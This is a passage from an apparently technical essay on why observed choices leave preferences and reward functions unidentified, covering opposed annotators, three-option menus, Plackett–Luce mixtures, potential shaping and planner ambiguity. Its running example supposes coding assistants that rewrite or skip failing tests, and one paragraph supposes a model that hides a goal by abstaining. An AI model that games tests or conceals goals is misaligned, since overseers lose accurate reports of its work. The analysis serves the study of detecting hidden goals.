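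The hidden variable in this table is the position of "repair", which is first, second, third or fourth equally often, so four equal classes fit the Swiss francs table perfectly. A two-class analysis of this table might find one class that favours the first two positions and another that favours the last two, although neither class exists. If the researcher recorded the order and recoded the answers by content, the two choices would be independent, and a single class would be enough.

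Using a new random order for each test would be worse, because every cell of the position table would then have the same expected count and the answers would contain no information about the assistants' preferences. The same problem arises when choices between two options are coded by position. Each position gets 50 per cent of the choices even if every assistant has the same preference. A 50 per cent split can also occur with correct coding, if the assistants have opposite preferences that cancel out.

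An experiment can also be symmetric by design. A researcher might train ten reference systems for each of the four options, so that each group favours a different one, and give them tests in which the options play equivalent roles. Recoding can't remove this symmetry, because the population itself is symmetric. Fitting two classes would be a mistake here, because there are four goals. Training different numbers of systems for each goal could produce a single best two-class solution, but it would still merge systems with different goals.

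If one more assistant joined the original 40, repaired the fault on the first test and reported the failure on the second, the tie would break and the first solution would lead the other two by about 0.4 in log-likelihood. But one assistant's choices are little reason to believe that repairing and reporting express the same goal. The first solution would also still be a surface, because every assistant would still have made only two choices.

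Empty and duplicate classes arise whenever a researcher fits more classes than the population contains, whether or not the data are symmetric and however many assistants take part. False zeros become rarer as the sample grows, if each assistant makes enough choices and the classes differ clearly. A researcher who breaks the symmetry therefore still has to choose the number of classes and check any estimate of zero.

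## Hidden preference types in pairwise comparisons

An even split between two options can hide opposite preferences even when the researcher has coded every answer correctly. Developers of language models often collect data with this weakness. To learn what people want, they ask annotators which of two responses to a prompt is better, then pool the answers of many anonymous people. In the extreme case, each respondent makes one comparison, so no two choices come from the same person. A latent class model with free class profiles could not recover any preference types from such data. A reward function allows stronger predictions, because the same function governs choices between many pairs. Economists and computer scientists have worked out how much this helps.

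### Opposite preferences cancel out

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, describe each response by a list of features, such as its relevance and style. Each annotator has a weight for every feature, and the value of a response is the weighted sum. Here β stands for the list of weights, and the rationality parameter, which had that symbol earlier, is fixed at 1. Boltzmann choice between two responses then takes a simple form, known as the Bradley–Terry model:

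P(first response) = σ(u), where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + exp(−u))

and u is the value of the first response minus the value of the second.

Suppose that half of the annotators have weights β and the other half have weights −β, so that each group dislikes whatever the other likes. For any pair of responses, the difference in value is u for one group and −u for the other. Because σ(−u) = 1 − σ(u), the proportion of annotators who choose the first response is

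½σ(u) + ½σ(−u) = ½σ(u) + ½(1 − σ(u)) = ½

The proof works for every pair and every β. If u is 2, for example, one group chooses the first response 88 per cent of the time and the other 12 per cent, which averages to 50. Doubling the weights, replacing them with unrelated ones, or setting them all to zero would leave the average at 50. An analyst with unlimited comparisons therefore can't distinguish two strongly opposed groups from a population that has no preference.

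Uneven splits cause a similar problem. If 70 per cent of annotators have weights β and 30 per cent have −β, the first response wins with probability 0.7σ(u) + 0.3(1 − σ(u)), which equals 0.3 + 0.4σ(u). A population in which 40 per cent have weights β and 60 per cent are indifferent gives the same probability for every pair, because the minority cancels out an equal share of the majority and both look indifferent. A developer who fitted a single reward function would therefore underestimate how strong the majority's preferences are. When u is 2, the first response wins 65 per cent of the time, the same rate as for a single Boltzmann chooser with a u of 0.63.

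### A third option

Asking each respondent to choose among three responses can reveal opposing preferences. Suppose the responses have values of 2, 1 and 0 to people with weights β, and therefore −2, −1 and 0 to people with weights −β. People with weights β mostly choose the first response and people with weights −β mostly choose the third, so both groups tend to avoid the middle one.

| Population | First | Middle | Third |
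|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone indifferent | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Half β, half −β | 37.8% | 24.5% | 37.8% |
| Half 2β, half −2β | 44.1% | 11.7% | 44.1% |

All three populations would split evenly on any pair of these responses.

The difference between two and three options comes from the shape of the Boltzmann formula. If an option has probability p, adding a small amount u to its value changes the probability by approximately

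p(1 − p)u + ½p(1 − p)(1 − 2p)u²

When half the population experiences the change as u and half as −u, the first term cancels. The second term is the same for both groups because it depends on u², but with two equally attractive options p is ½, so 1 − 2p is zero and this term vanishes too. With three equally attractive options, p is ⅓ and the average change in p is u²/27, so the analyst can measure how strong the preferences are even though the two groups' preferences are opposite.

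Fox, Kim and colleagues (2012), in *The random coefficients logit model is identified*, proved a much more general result. Under four conditions, which Chidambaram and colleagues restate for language-model feedback, one choice from each of infinitely many respondents determines the whole distribution of β:

- Each respondent chooses among at least three options.
- The options' features vary freely in every direction, at least within a small region around zero.
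- Respondents' weights are independent of the features of the options they see.
- Extreme weights are rare enough for the averages of the powers of β (its moments) to determine its distribution. Normal, uniform and exponential distributions all satisfy this requirement, known as the Carleman condition.

The result also assumes that respondents follow the Boltzmann formula, that values are weighted sums, and that the analyst knows the features. It allows any number of types, and the weights may vary continuously.

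Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, prove a related result without using the Boltzmann formula. They assume that the values people attach to a set of options follow a multivariate normal distribution, so someone who values one option highly may also tend to value another highly. They prove that, with three or more options, infinitely many combinations of averages and correlations make identical predictions for every pair. If all the averages are equal, for instance, every pair splits evenly whatever the correlations are. Choices of the best of three options, however, determine both the averages and the correlations, apart from an arbitrary zero point and unit of value.

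### The experiment with opposed personalities

Chidambaram and colleagues tested the remedy on simulated users of three personality types. They used 990 phrases, such as "act wild and crazy", each scored on one of the five main personality traits. Type 1 users favour phrases that express openness, extraversion and emotional stability. Type 2 users have the opposite weights. Type 3 users favour conscientiousness and agreeableness. The three types make up 30, 30 and 40 per cent of the population, and each user chooses once, from either two or three phrases.

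The researchers then trained language models by direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts a model to favour the chosen answers without fitting a separate reward function. Their version of DPO uses an EM algorithm to infer each user's type and trains one model per type. For each type, the table shows how often the best of these models ranked the answer those users chose above the one they rejected.

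| Training method | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True types known, large dataset | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |
| Types inferred from choices among three | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| Types inferred from choices between two | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| One model for everyone | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |

Three-option data improved accuracy for the two opposed types, Types 1 and 2. For Type 3, pairwise data did slightly better, and a single model for everyone did better still. The single model probably did well because Types 1 and 2 cancel out in pairwise data, leaving only Type 3's preferences to learn. Three-option data still produced larger reward margins for all three types, including 0.73 against 0.59 for Type 3. The margin measures how strongly training has shifted the model towards the chosen answer and away from the rejected one.

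The gains are much smaller than the theorem might lead a developer to expect. With three options, accuracy for the opposed types was still about 18 percentage points below that of models trained with the true types. Some of the improvement may also be unrelated to identifiability, since a choice among three phrases contains more information than a choice between two.

### Four fixed options

The theorem relies on many different menus of actions, but an observer of an AI system may have only a few actions to offer it. Let a, b, c and d stand for repairing a fault, reporting it, rewriting the test and skipping the test. Suppose each coding assistant has a fixed ranking of these actions and always takes the highest-ranked one available. The ranking abcd, for example, puts repairing first and skipping last. In Population A, half of the assistants have the ranking abcd and half have badc. In Population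 B, half have abdc and half have bacd.

| Available actions | Choices in both populations |
|---|---|
| a and b, with or without others | half a, half b |
| a but not b | always a |
| b but not a | always b |
| only c and d | half c, half d |

The table covers all 11 menus with at least two actions, so an observer who sees one choice per anonymous assistant cannot tell the populations apart. The difference between them could still matter to a developer. When assistants that prefer repairing can neither repair nor report, those in Population A rewrite the test, while those in Population B skip it.

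An observer can distinguish Populations A and B by offering each assistant two choices, one between a and b and one between c and d, and linking its answers. In Population A, the assistants that choose a also choose c, and those that choose b also choose d. In Population B, those that choose a also choose d, and those that choose b also choose c. Intermediate populations fit the single-choice data too. For any t from 0 to ½, a share t of the assistants could have the ranking abcd and an equal share badc, with the rest divided equally between abdc and bacd. The proportion of assistants that choose both a and c is then t. Two hidden classes usually require three linked choices, but two are enough here because assistants with fixed rankings never answer at random.

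Economists call a population of this kind a random utility model. Different populations can produce the same choices, a result that Lin (2026), in *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility*, credits to Peter Fishburn's 1998 work. Lin (2020), in *Random Non-Expected Utility*, cites a 1986 example by Barberá and Pattanaik. According to Lin (2026), Turansick (2022) gave exact conditions for choice frequencies to fit only one population, and Suleymanov (2024) defined a restricted class of populations that contains exactly one match for any set of frequencies. That match is correct only if the real population belongs to the class.

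Restrictions on preferences can be easier to justify. Suppose that everyone agrees which of three prizes is best and which is worst, and maximises expected utility without error. If the best prize has a value of 1 and the worst 0, each person gives the middle prize a value v between them. People then choose between the middle prize for certain and a gamble that pays the best prize with probability t and the worst otherwise. Those with v below t take the gamble, so varying t reveals the whole distribution of v. Lin proves a version for any number of prizes, building on a 2006 theorem by Gul and Pesendorfer. The method needs only anonymous choices between two options. It is consistent with the proof about β and −β, because people who agree on the best and worst prizes can't have opposite preferences.

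This result can fail under slightly different assumptions. Weighted expected utility generalises expected utility by giving some prizes more influence than their probabilities warrant. Under this model, Lin finds that choices determine the distribution of preferences with three prizes but not with four. Lin also constructs a population whose choice frequencies fit expected utility perfectly, although no individual maximises expected utility. By the same reasoning, the choices of a population of assistants could fit a mixture of reward functions even if no assistant had any of those functions.

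### Why the three-option theorem still holds

The four-ranking example is consistent with the theorem, even though it includes menus of three and four actions, because the actions' features never vary. Suppose the observer could create new actions. Let x measure how far an action leans towards repairing rather than reporting, and y how far it leans towards rewriting rather than skipping. The two types in Population A then have weights of (1, 1) and (−1, −1) on x and y, and those in Population B have (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Everyone also highly values a third feature, which keeps a and b above c and d.

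The observer now offers three actions that have the same value for that further feature and (x, y) values of (1, 1), (0, 0) and (−1, −1). Members of Population A value them at 2, 0 and −2, or the reverse, so under Boltzmann choice they take the middle action 12 per cent of the time. For members of Population B, x and y cancel out, so all three actions are equally good and they take the middle one a third of the time. An observer restricted to the original four actions can't run this test.

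The theorem also assumes that choosers make mistakes, and mistakes can be informative even when the options are fixed. Suppose that each assistant is ten times as likely to choose an action as the next one in its ranking when only those two are available. If the observer offers only a and c, assistants in Population A choose c 1.0 per cent of the time, compared with 4.6 per cent in Population B. The rate is higher in Population B because a and c are neighbours in the ranking bacd, so assistants with that ranking often confuse them. If each action were 100 times as likely as the next, the rates would be 0.01 and 0.5 per cent, and if choosers were perfectly consistent, the difference would disappear. An observer who relies on such mistakes has to trust that the Boltzmann formula describes rare errors correctly.

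### How many types can rankings reveal?

The *Plackett–Luce model* applies Boltzmann choice to whole rankings. A respondent picks a favourite, choosing each option with probability proportional to its weight, then picks the next in the same way from those that remain, and so on. In *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models*, Zhao, Piech and Xia (2016) studied populations containing several types, each with its own weights, in which every respondent ranks all the options once.

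They proved that k types are not identifiable if there are 2k − 1 or fewer options. For two types, three options are therefore too few, and Zhao and colleagues showed that four are always enough. Their construction gives a simple example with three options:

| | Share of assistants | Weights for repair, report and rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Population C | 70% | 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 |
| | 30% | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 |
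| Population D | 20% | 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 |
| | 80% | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 |

In both populations, assistants rank repairing first 52 per cent of the time, second 29.3 per cent and last 18.7 per cent. The other two actions are interchangeable, so each of the six rankings is as common in C as in D. But every assistant in C prefers repairing, while a fifth of those in D prefer both other actions to it. The three-option theorem avoids this ambiguity because it assumes that the options' features vary, whereas here the same three options appear every time.

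Generic identifiability allows many more types. With at least six options, Zhao and colleagues prove it for up to

⌊(m − 2)/2⌋!

types, where m is the number of options, the brackets mean rounding down and the exclamation mark is a factorial. That gives two types for six options, six for eight and 24 for ten. The proof builds on Kruskal's theorem and, like other generic results, allows exceptions. With eight options, for example, some populations of five types are still ambiguous.

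Gormley and Murphy (2008) fitted four types to ballots that ranked five candidates in an Irish election, and interpreted the types as voting blocs. Zhao and colleagues apply their results to this study. Four types are not identifiable with fewer than eight options, and the generic guarantee doesn't cover four types with five options. Another set of blocs might therefore fit the ballots equally well, though Zhao and colleagues don't show that one does.

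Anonymous single choices can sometimes replace full rankings. In *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders*, Zhao and Xia (2019) proved that two types are identifiable from single choices if the menus include every set of two, three and four options, but not if the menus have at most three options. The larger menus help because the analyst can calculate some ranking probabilities by subtracting one choice rate from another. For example, the probability of ranking a first and b second among four options is the rate at which respondents choose b when a is missing, minus the rate at which they choose b from all four.

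### Noise, lasting disagreement and forced answers

All of these methods assume that respondents have preferences to recover. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, take a step back and ask what an even split can mean. Respondents may all be equally undecided and answer at random. They may hold firm, opposite preferences. Or they may have no preference to report, because the options are tied, incomparable or both unacceptable, and answer only because the form requires it. Two changes to the survey tell these cases apart:

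| Cause of the even split | Same respondent repeats their answer | Respondent abstains if allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 50% | 0% |
| Lasting disagreement | 100% | 0% |
| Forced answers | 50% | 100% |

Real data can combine all three, so Saravanan and colleagues define a quantity for each part. They score a choice of the first option as 1 and of the second as −1, and call the average score μ. They measure lasting disagreement by τ, the variance of individual respondents' average scores. They use α for the probability that a respondent would choose neither option if allowed. Anonymous forced choices reveal only μ. If 70 per cent of answers favour the first option, μ is 0.4, but τ could be anywhere from 0 to 0.84 and α from 0 to 0.6, although a high value of one limits the other.

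Asking each respondent the same question twice determines τ:

τ = average of (first answer × second answer) − μ²

Equivalently, τ is twice the amount by which disagreement between different respondents exceeds disagreement between one respondent's two answers. Letting respondents abstain reveals α directly. The researchers prove that repeated questions alone cannot determine α, nor can an option to abstain alone determine τ. In their simulations, a rule based only on forced choices did little better than chance at deciding whether to average out disagreement, personalise the system or ask for more information. Only a rule that used both repeats and abstentions chose reliably among all three.

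Two answers show how much lasting disagreement there is, but not which classes produce it. For example, τ is 0.36 in two of the earlier models of assistants that face failing tests, although frequent rewriters make up half of the assistants in one and 30 per cent in the other. Saravanan and colleagues acknowledge that even a correct τ may not reflect different values, because respondents could instead differ consistently in how they interpret the question.

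### Asking a model instead of an annotator

The algebra is the same for AI systems as for people. *Identifying Behavioral Types* (Kops, Manzini and colleagues, 2026) notes that hidden types can be different individuals or different states of one decision maker, which would include a language model that adopts different personas in different runs. If a log contains one comparison per run, opposite personas cancel out just as opposite annotators do. The paper also shows that choices from a single menu can determine the shares of the types only if each type can be matched with a different option that it sometimes chooses, so finding the shares of four personas from one menu requires at least four options.

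A researcher can link several choices to the same respondent more easily with AI systems than with anonymous annotators. Chidambaram and colleagues point out that a respondent's weights follow from enough varied comparisons, because the difference in value between two options equals the logarithm of p / (1 − p), where p is the probability of choosing the first. With three features, three suitable pairs are enough if the researcher knows each choice probability. A model can answer the same question 1,000 times, which few people would do, and for a nearly even choice that would estimate the difference in value with a standard error of about 0.06. But realistic descriptions of responses may need thousands of features, and a hidden goal could depend on a feature the researcher left out.

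This calculation also assumes the model has the same weights in every run. If its persona varies between runs, the researcher should repeat the comparison in separate copies of one run instead of in new conversations.

A researcher can also easily offer three options and assign menus at random, as the theorem requires. But preferences may still depend on the options if the menu influences which persona the model adopts. For example, a menu that includes deleting a user's files might bring out a more cautious persona than one that doesn't. The distribution of β would then change from menu to menu, and the theorem wouldn't apply.

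Repeats and abstentions are harder to interpret with language models. At a temperature of zero, a model normally gives the same answer every time, so even a slight preference looks firm. Saravanan and colleagues assume that respondents with no preference choose as if by tossing a fair coin when they have to answer, but a model might always pick the option listed first. If the order stays the same, its repeated answers will look like a lasting preference. Randomising the order for every repeat, and recording which option the model chose rather than its position, makes these answers equivalent to fair coin tosses.

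Abstentions may be harder to interpret. A model could abstain because its developers trained it not to express opinions, even if it consistently favours one option when it has to act. A model that conceals a goal could also abstain on exactly the comparisons that would reveal it. In either case, the abstention rate would overstate how often the model has no preference.

Response times are another remedy for human data. In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) use a psychological model in which people decide faster when they strongly prefer one option. They prove that choices and response times together recover the population's average preference, even if each anonymous person answers only once. The proof assumes that everyone needs the same amount of evidence before deciding. If two groups of equal size have opposite preferences,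 the average is still zero, though unusually fast answers would suggest that people weren't indifferent.

A language model's response time depends largely on the length of its answer and the hardware, so this method doesn't transfer directly. But a researcher with access to the model's output probabilities can record how likely each answer was, as well as which one the model gave. Opposed personas with u at 2 and −2 would then give probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, even with one comparison per run. If the model reasons in writing before it answers, the final probability may mostly reflect a conclusion it has already written, so the researcher has to measure the probability before the reasoning begins or average it over many samples of reasoning.

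## Why known choice probabilities leave the reward function open

Suppose a researcher knows the choice probabilities of every class exactly. That would complete a latent class analysis, in which the analyst wants only the class shares and profiles. But the reward function behind each profile would still be unknown, and usually infinitely many reward functions could have produced it.

Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that choice probabilities show how much better one action is than another in the same situation, but not how good either is. An agent with two actions in each of two situations has only two independent choice probabilities, but its reward function has four numbers. Two of the four dimensions therefore remain undetermined, even if the researcher knows β and everything about the environment.

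### Two agents that behave alike

Suppose an agent is always in one of two places, A or B, and at each step either stays or moves. Staying in A earns a reward of 1, staying in B earns 2, and moving earns 0. The agent has a *discount* of 0.9, which means a reward counts 0.9 times as much if it comes one step later, 0.81 times as much if two steps later, and so on.

Staying in B forever is worth 2 + 1.8 + 1.62 + …, or 20. Moving from A to B and then staying there is worth 0.9 × 20 = 18. If the agent stays in A for one more step and then moves, it gets 1 + 0.9 × 18 = 17.2, so moving immediately is better by 0.8. In B, going back to A is worth 0.9 × 18 = 16.2, so staying is better by 3.8.

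*Potential shaping* changes the payments without changing these gaps. It gives each place s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adjusts the payment for every step from s to s′:

new payment = old payment + 0.9 × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

A second agent has the payments that result from a potential of 0 at A and 10 at B:

| | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Payment for staying in A | 1 | 1 + 0 − 0 = 1 |
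| Payment for moving from A to B | 0 | 0 + 9 − 0 = 9 |
| Payment for staying in B | 2 | 2 + 9 − 10 = 1 |
| Payment for moving from B to A | 0 | 0 + 0 − 10 = −10 |
| Value of staying and of moving, in A | 17.2 and 18 | 17.2 and 18 |
| Value of staying and of moving, in B | 20 and 16.2 | 10 and 6.2 |

In B, both values fall by 10, so staying is still better by 3.8, and in A nothing changes. With β at 1, both agents move from A with probability 0.69 and stay in B with probability 0.98. The adjustments cancel because an agent that arrives in B gains 0.9 × 10 = 9 and then loses 10 on the next step, a loss that discounting reduces to 9. Over the agent's whole future, the only adjustment that remains is the potential of its starting place, which is the same whichever action it takes.

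An observer who saw the payments would describe the two agents very differently. The first likes being in B, while the second likes travelling to B, is no happier there than in A, and hates to leave. Other potentials lead to other descriptions. For example, with 18 at A and 20 at B, the payments become 0 for moving from A and for staying in B, −0.8 for staying in A, and −3.8 for leaving B. An agent with these payments has no reason to look ahead, because the best future is worth zero from either place.

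Rawat and Rust describe a similar solution for a variant of Boltzmann choice in which the agent accounts for its own future randomness. In that model, the logarithm of the choice probabilities is always a reward function that fits the behaviour perfectly. A method that returned this reward function would only be restating the policy on a log scale.

### What each kind of data can rule out

How much stays open depends on how the agent chooses. Ng and Russell's original problem concerned an agent that never makes mistakes. Let a, b, c and d be the payments for staying in A, moving to B, staying in B and moving to A. An agent with a discount of 0.9 does best by always moving from A and always staying in B if

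0.1b + 0.9c ≥ a and 1.9c − 0.9b ≥ d

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) restates Ng and Russell's general theorem that the reward functions that fit an optimal policy are the solutions of a set of linear inequalities like these. Many solutions have little in common with the true reward function. The reward for staying in A could be −100, since an agent that never stays there reveals only that it prefers something else. If all four rewards are equal, both conditions hold exactly, because every choice is then equally good. Amin and Singh point out that no amount of further observation can exclude this constant reward function.

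Boltzmann choice is more informative because the rate of mistakes shows how large the gaps are. If β is 1, the two inequalities become two equations:

0.1b + 0.9c − a = 0.8 and 1.9c − 0.9b − d = 3.8

A constant reward no longer fits, since it predicts an even split in both places. Doubling all the payments doesn't fit either, because the agent would then move from A 83 per cent of the time instead of 69. But a researcher who doesn't know β can't rule out doubled payments with a halved β, because that combination predicts the same choices.

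*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) identifies exactly which changes to a reward function cannot be detected from each kind of data. For Boltzmann choice with a known β, it proves that there are two kinds of undetectable change. One is potential shaping. The other, which we can call *redistribution*, shifts reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the average. Suppose the coding assistant submits a program to a review that passes half of all submissions. Its reward might be 10 if the program passes and 0 if it fails, or the reverse. Submitting is worth 5 on average either way, so the assistant submits equally often whether it wants the program to pass or to fail.

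Skalse and colleagues also considered a judge who compares two stretches of behaviour and tends to choose the one with the higher total reward, with Boltzmann noise. The judge's choices can distinguish the two agents' reward functions, because a single step of staying in A earns 1 under both, while a single move to B earns 0 under the first and 9 under the second. The choices cannot distinguish them if the judge compares only complete futures that start in A, because staying forever is worth 10 and moving to B for good is worth 18 under both reward functions.

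| Change to the reward function | Optimal behaviour | Boltzmann choice | Comparisons of whole futures from one start | Comparisons of any two stretches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make all payments equal | Hidden | Visible | Visible | Visible |
| Multiply all payments by a positive number | Hidden | Visible | Visible | Visible |
| Potential shaping | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden | Visible |
| Redistribution between outcomes | Hidden | Hidden | Visible | Visible |

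The last three columns assume Boltzmann noise with a known β. The table has no separate row for adding the same amount to every payment, because that is a kind of shaping. For example, a potential of −10 at both places adds 1 to every payment.

Skalse and colleagues stress that the apparent solution in the last column depends heavily on the exact form of the noise. A judge who never made mistakes would reveal only which stretch is better, not by how much, so even the scale of the rewards would be lost. Comparisons are also a different kind of evidence from choices. A researcher who asks an AI system which of two stretches it prefers has to assume that it judges by the same reward function that guides its actions.

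### Which ambiguities are harmless

An ambiguity is harmless if it can never change a decision. Amin and Singh show that adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying every reward by a positive number, never changes the decisions of optimal agents whose rewards depend only on the state they reach. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states lead to the same behaviour in every environment as rewards of 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1. Amin and Singh compare the difference to counting in dollars or in cents.

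Even these two changes matter if another payment or a fine stays fixed. Subtracting 3 from each of the first agent's payments doesn't change its behavior. But if the agent can also quit for a payment of 0, it now quits at once, because every other option loses money. Scale matters when a developer introduces a fine. If each step of staying in B costs 1.5, the first agent settles in A. An agent with twice the payments and half the β behaved identically before the fine, but it still prefers B afterward.

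Shaping and redistribution are harmless as long as conditions stay the same. Skalse and Abate prove that if an agent follows the Boltzmann formula, every reward function that fits its policy ranks all possible policies in the same order as the true one. A researcher could therefore use any of them to train another agent for the same environment with the same discount. Some predictions about new conditions are also safe. For example, the fine of 1.5 sends both agents to A, because it changes each plan's value by the same amount for one agent as for the other. Rawat and Rust cite work from 2021 and 2026 that identifies other predictions of this kind.

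Now let the discount fall from 0.9 to 0.4 while both agents keep their payments.

| Discount of 0.4 | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Value of staying in A | 1.67 | 4.87 |
| Value of moving from A to B | 1.33 | 9.67 |
| Best action in A | Stay | Move |
| Probability of moving from A, with β at 1 | 42% | 99% |

The first agent no longer finds it worthwhile to give up a payment now for larger ones later. The second agent gets its 9 immediately, so it still moves. The shaping used a discount of 0.9, so at 0.4 the potentials no longer cancel, and they leave a bonus of (0.9 − 0.4) × 10 = 5 for every step that ends in B.

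The discount could change even if the agent itself did not. An agent that values rewards equally whenever they arrive, but faces a 10 per cent chance after each step that its task will end, makes the same plans as one with a discount of 0.9. If that chance rose to 60 per cent, the agent would plan as if its discount were 0.4.

A much smaller change in the discount can be enough. With a potential of −1,000 at B, the agent gets 1 for staying in A, −900 for moving to B, 102 for staying in B and 1,000 for moving to A. At a discount of 0.9, this agent also behaves exactly like the first. At 0.89, it has an effective penalty of 10 for every step that ends in B, so it stays in A and leaves B, the opposite of what the first agent does in both places. Skalse and Abate prove that, however small the change in the discount, some reward functions that fit the old behaviour are as wrong as possible about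 the new conditions, except in environments where actions have no effect on what happens next. A researcher could rule out rewards as extreme as 1,000 by limiting their size, but that limit would be an extra assumption.

Redistribution becomes harmful when the probabilities of outcomes change. If the review starts passing 90 per cent of programs, submitting is worth 9 to the assistant that wants to pass and 1 to the assistant that wants to fail. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the outcome probabilities differ from those in the original data, redistribution can give an action any average reward.

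Whether a shaped reward function still produces the same behavior as the original after the environment changes depends on what it rewards. Suppose the road from A to B closes, so an agent that tries to move remains in A. The first agent gets nothing for trying, so it stays. If the second agent's 9 is a reward for arriving in B, the shaping formula gives 0 for a failed attempt, and the second agent stays as well. But if the 9 is a reward for setting out, the second agent will set out at every step. Economists usually attach rewards to actions, which is why Rawat and Rust warn that shaped reward functions lead to different predictions in a new environment.

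They also describe an experiment by Fu and colleagues (2018) that shows this failure clearly. A simulated four-legged ant learned to walk from demonstrations, and the researchers then disabled two of its legs. One method had learned a reward that mixed the ant's goal with the mechanics of its original body, and with that reward the ant failed completely. Fu and colleagues' method estimated the shaping separately and removed it, and with the remaining reward the ant learned to crawl instead. Their proof that the method finds the true reward, up to a constant, assumes that actions have deterministic outcomes and that rewards depend only on the state.

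### Two goals in one class

Suppose a population consists of equal numbers of the first and second agents, all with a discount of 0.9. A researcher repeatedly places each agent in A or B and records its choice. The two kinds of agent have identical profiles, so the covariance between any two items is zero, as it would be for any other mix of the two kinds. Every item has Kruskal rank 1, and combining items doesn't raise it, so Kruskal's condition fails no matter how many items the researcher adds.

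The population has two goal classes but only one hidden class, because all the agents share a single set of answer probabilities. A latent class analysis that finds one class is therefore correct, but this doesn't show that the agents share a goal. The earlier remedies, such as longer rows, more agents or better starting points for the algorithm, would not help. Two classes appear only when the researcher includes a situation in which the goals lead to different choices. For example, with a discount of 0.4, the two goal classes' probabilities of moving from A differ by 0.57, and the covariance between two such items is about 0.08.

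This makes the ambiguity more dangerous than label switching, which never affects a prediction about the population. A developer who tested both kinds of agent at a discount of 0.9 could reasonably treat them as interchangeable and would discover the difference only after the conditions changed.

### Reward or ability

Everything so far relies on a known behavioural model. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They call the link between reward and behaviour a *planner*, which includes all of an agent's skill, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour that the planner and the reward produce together.

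Here are four explanations of an agent that always moves from A and always stays in B. The payments are in the same order as before: staying in A, moving to B, staying in B and moving to A.

| Planner | Payments |
|---|---|
| Fully rational: follows the best plan | 1, 0, 2, 0 |
| Fully anti-rational: follows the worst plan | −1, 0, −2, 0 |
| Short-sighted: takes the largest immediate payment | 0, 1, 1, 0 |
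| Indifferent: moves from A and stays in B whatever the payments | Any |

The anti-rational agent hates being in B and always does what will make it most miserable. This account is absurd, but it fits the agent's behaviour perfectly in this environment and every other, because minimising the negative of a reward is the same as maximising the reward. Varying the conditions therefore cannot separate this agent from its rational counterpart, though it can separate the two agents in the earlier example. The coding assistant also has an anti-rational counterpart. With scores of −2, −1 and 0 for repairing, reporting and rewriting, and β at −1, the Boltzmann formula again gives 67, 24 and 9 per cent.

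If a developer trained a more capable system to maximise the agent's reward in the example with A and B, the system would go to B under the rational explanation and avoid it under the anti-rational one. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, when nothing is known about the planner, any policy the new system follows could lose at least half as much as the worst possible mistake, for some reward function that fits the evidence.

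Preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out the alternatives. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward together. By this measure, the anti-rational explanation is almost as simple as the rational one, because it needs only two extra minus signs. The short-sighted and indifferent explanations are even harder to dismiss. The policy can be calculated from the planner and the reward, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy. A few lines of code are enough to turn a policy into either of these two explanations, so both are close to that minimum.

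They argue that a realistic account of a person is much longer, because it would have to specify, for example, how strongly irrelevant numbers influence what someone will pay and why the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A preference for simplicity would then favour the explanations that nobody believes.

Armstrong and Mindermann present this last step as a conjecture. The whole argument assumes a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent one in which the true explanation is a single symbol. The conjecture also assumes that human biases are complex, so it may not hold for a small agent with a simple planner. The argument about minus signs doesn't depend on the conjecture and applies to any agent.

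### Assumptions that narrow the answer

Armstrong and Mindermann don't consider the problem hopeless, because people constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and they often agree. Observation alone can't support these judgements, so people must share what the paper calls *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Requiring β to be positive is a very weak assumption of this kind, but it rules out the assistant's anti-rational double.

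The researcher may not need to know the planner exactly. Skalse and Abate examine methods that assume Boltzmann choice when the agent follows another rule. Such a method still infers the best actions correctly if the agent takes every action at least occasionally and its best action most often. For the inferred reward function to rank the other policies correctly too, the agent has to follow the Boltzmann formula, although the method may use the wrong β. For the coding assistant, the weaker condition would be enough to conclude that repairing is best, but not that reporting is better than rewriting, which a developer needs to know when the fault can't be repaired.

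Assuming the wrong discount is more damaging. Suppose the first agent has a discount of 0.4 and never makes mistakes, so it stays wherever it is. A researcher who assumes a discount of 0.9, and knows that moving pays nothing, would conclude that staying in A pays at least 90 per cent as much as staying in B, when it actually pays half as much.

The agent might not have a constant discount. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives the example of a person deciding whether to join a gym. Joining has a reward of −1, exercising has a reward of −16, and the benefits that follow have a reward of 30. The person divides a reward by 2 if it is one step away, by 3 if it is two steps away, and so on. This is called hyperbolic discounting, and it often describes people better than a constant discount does. Before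 joining, the whole plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, so the person signs up. At the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so the person goes home. It isn't obvious which decision reflects what the person wants. The paper proves that, for agents without a constant discount, behaviour generally doesn't reveal enough about the reward function to identify the best policy, even with unlimited data.

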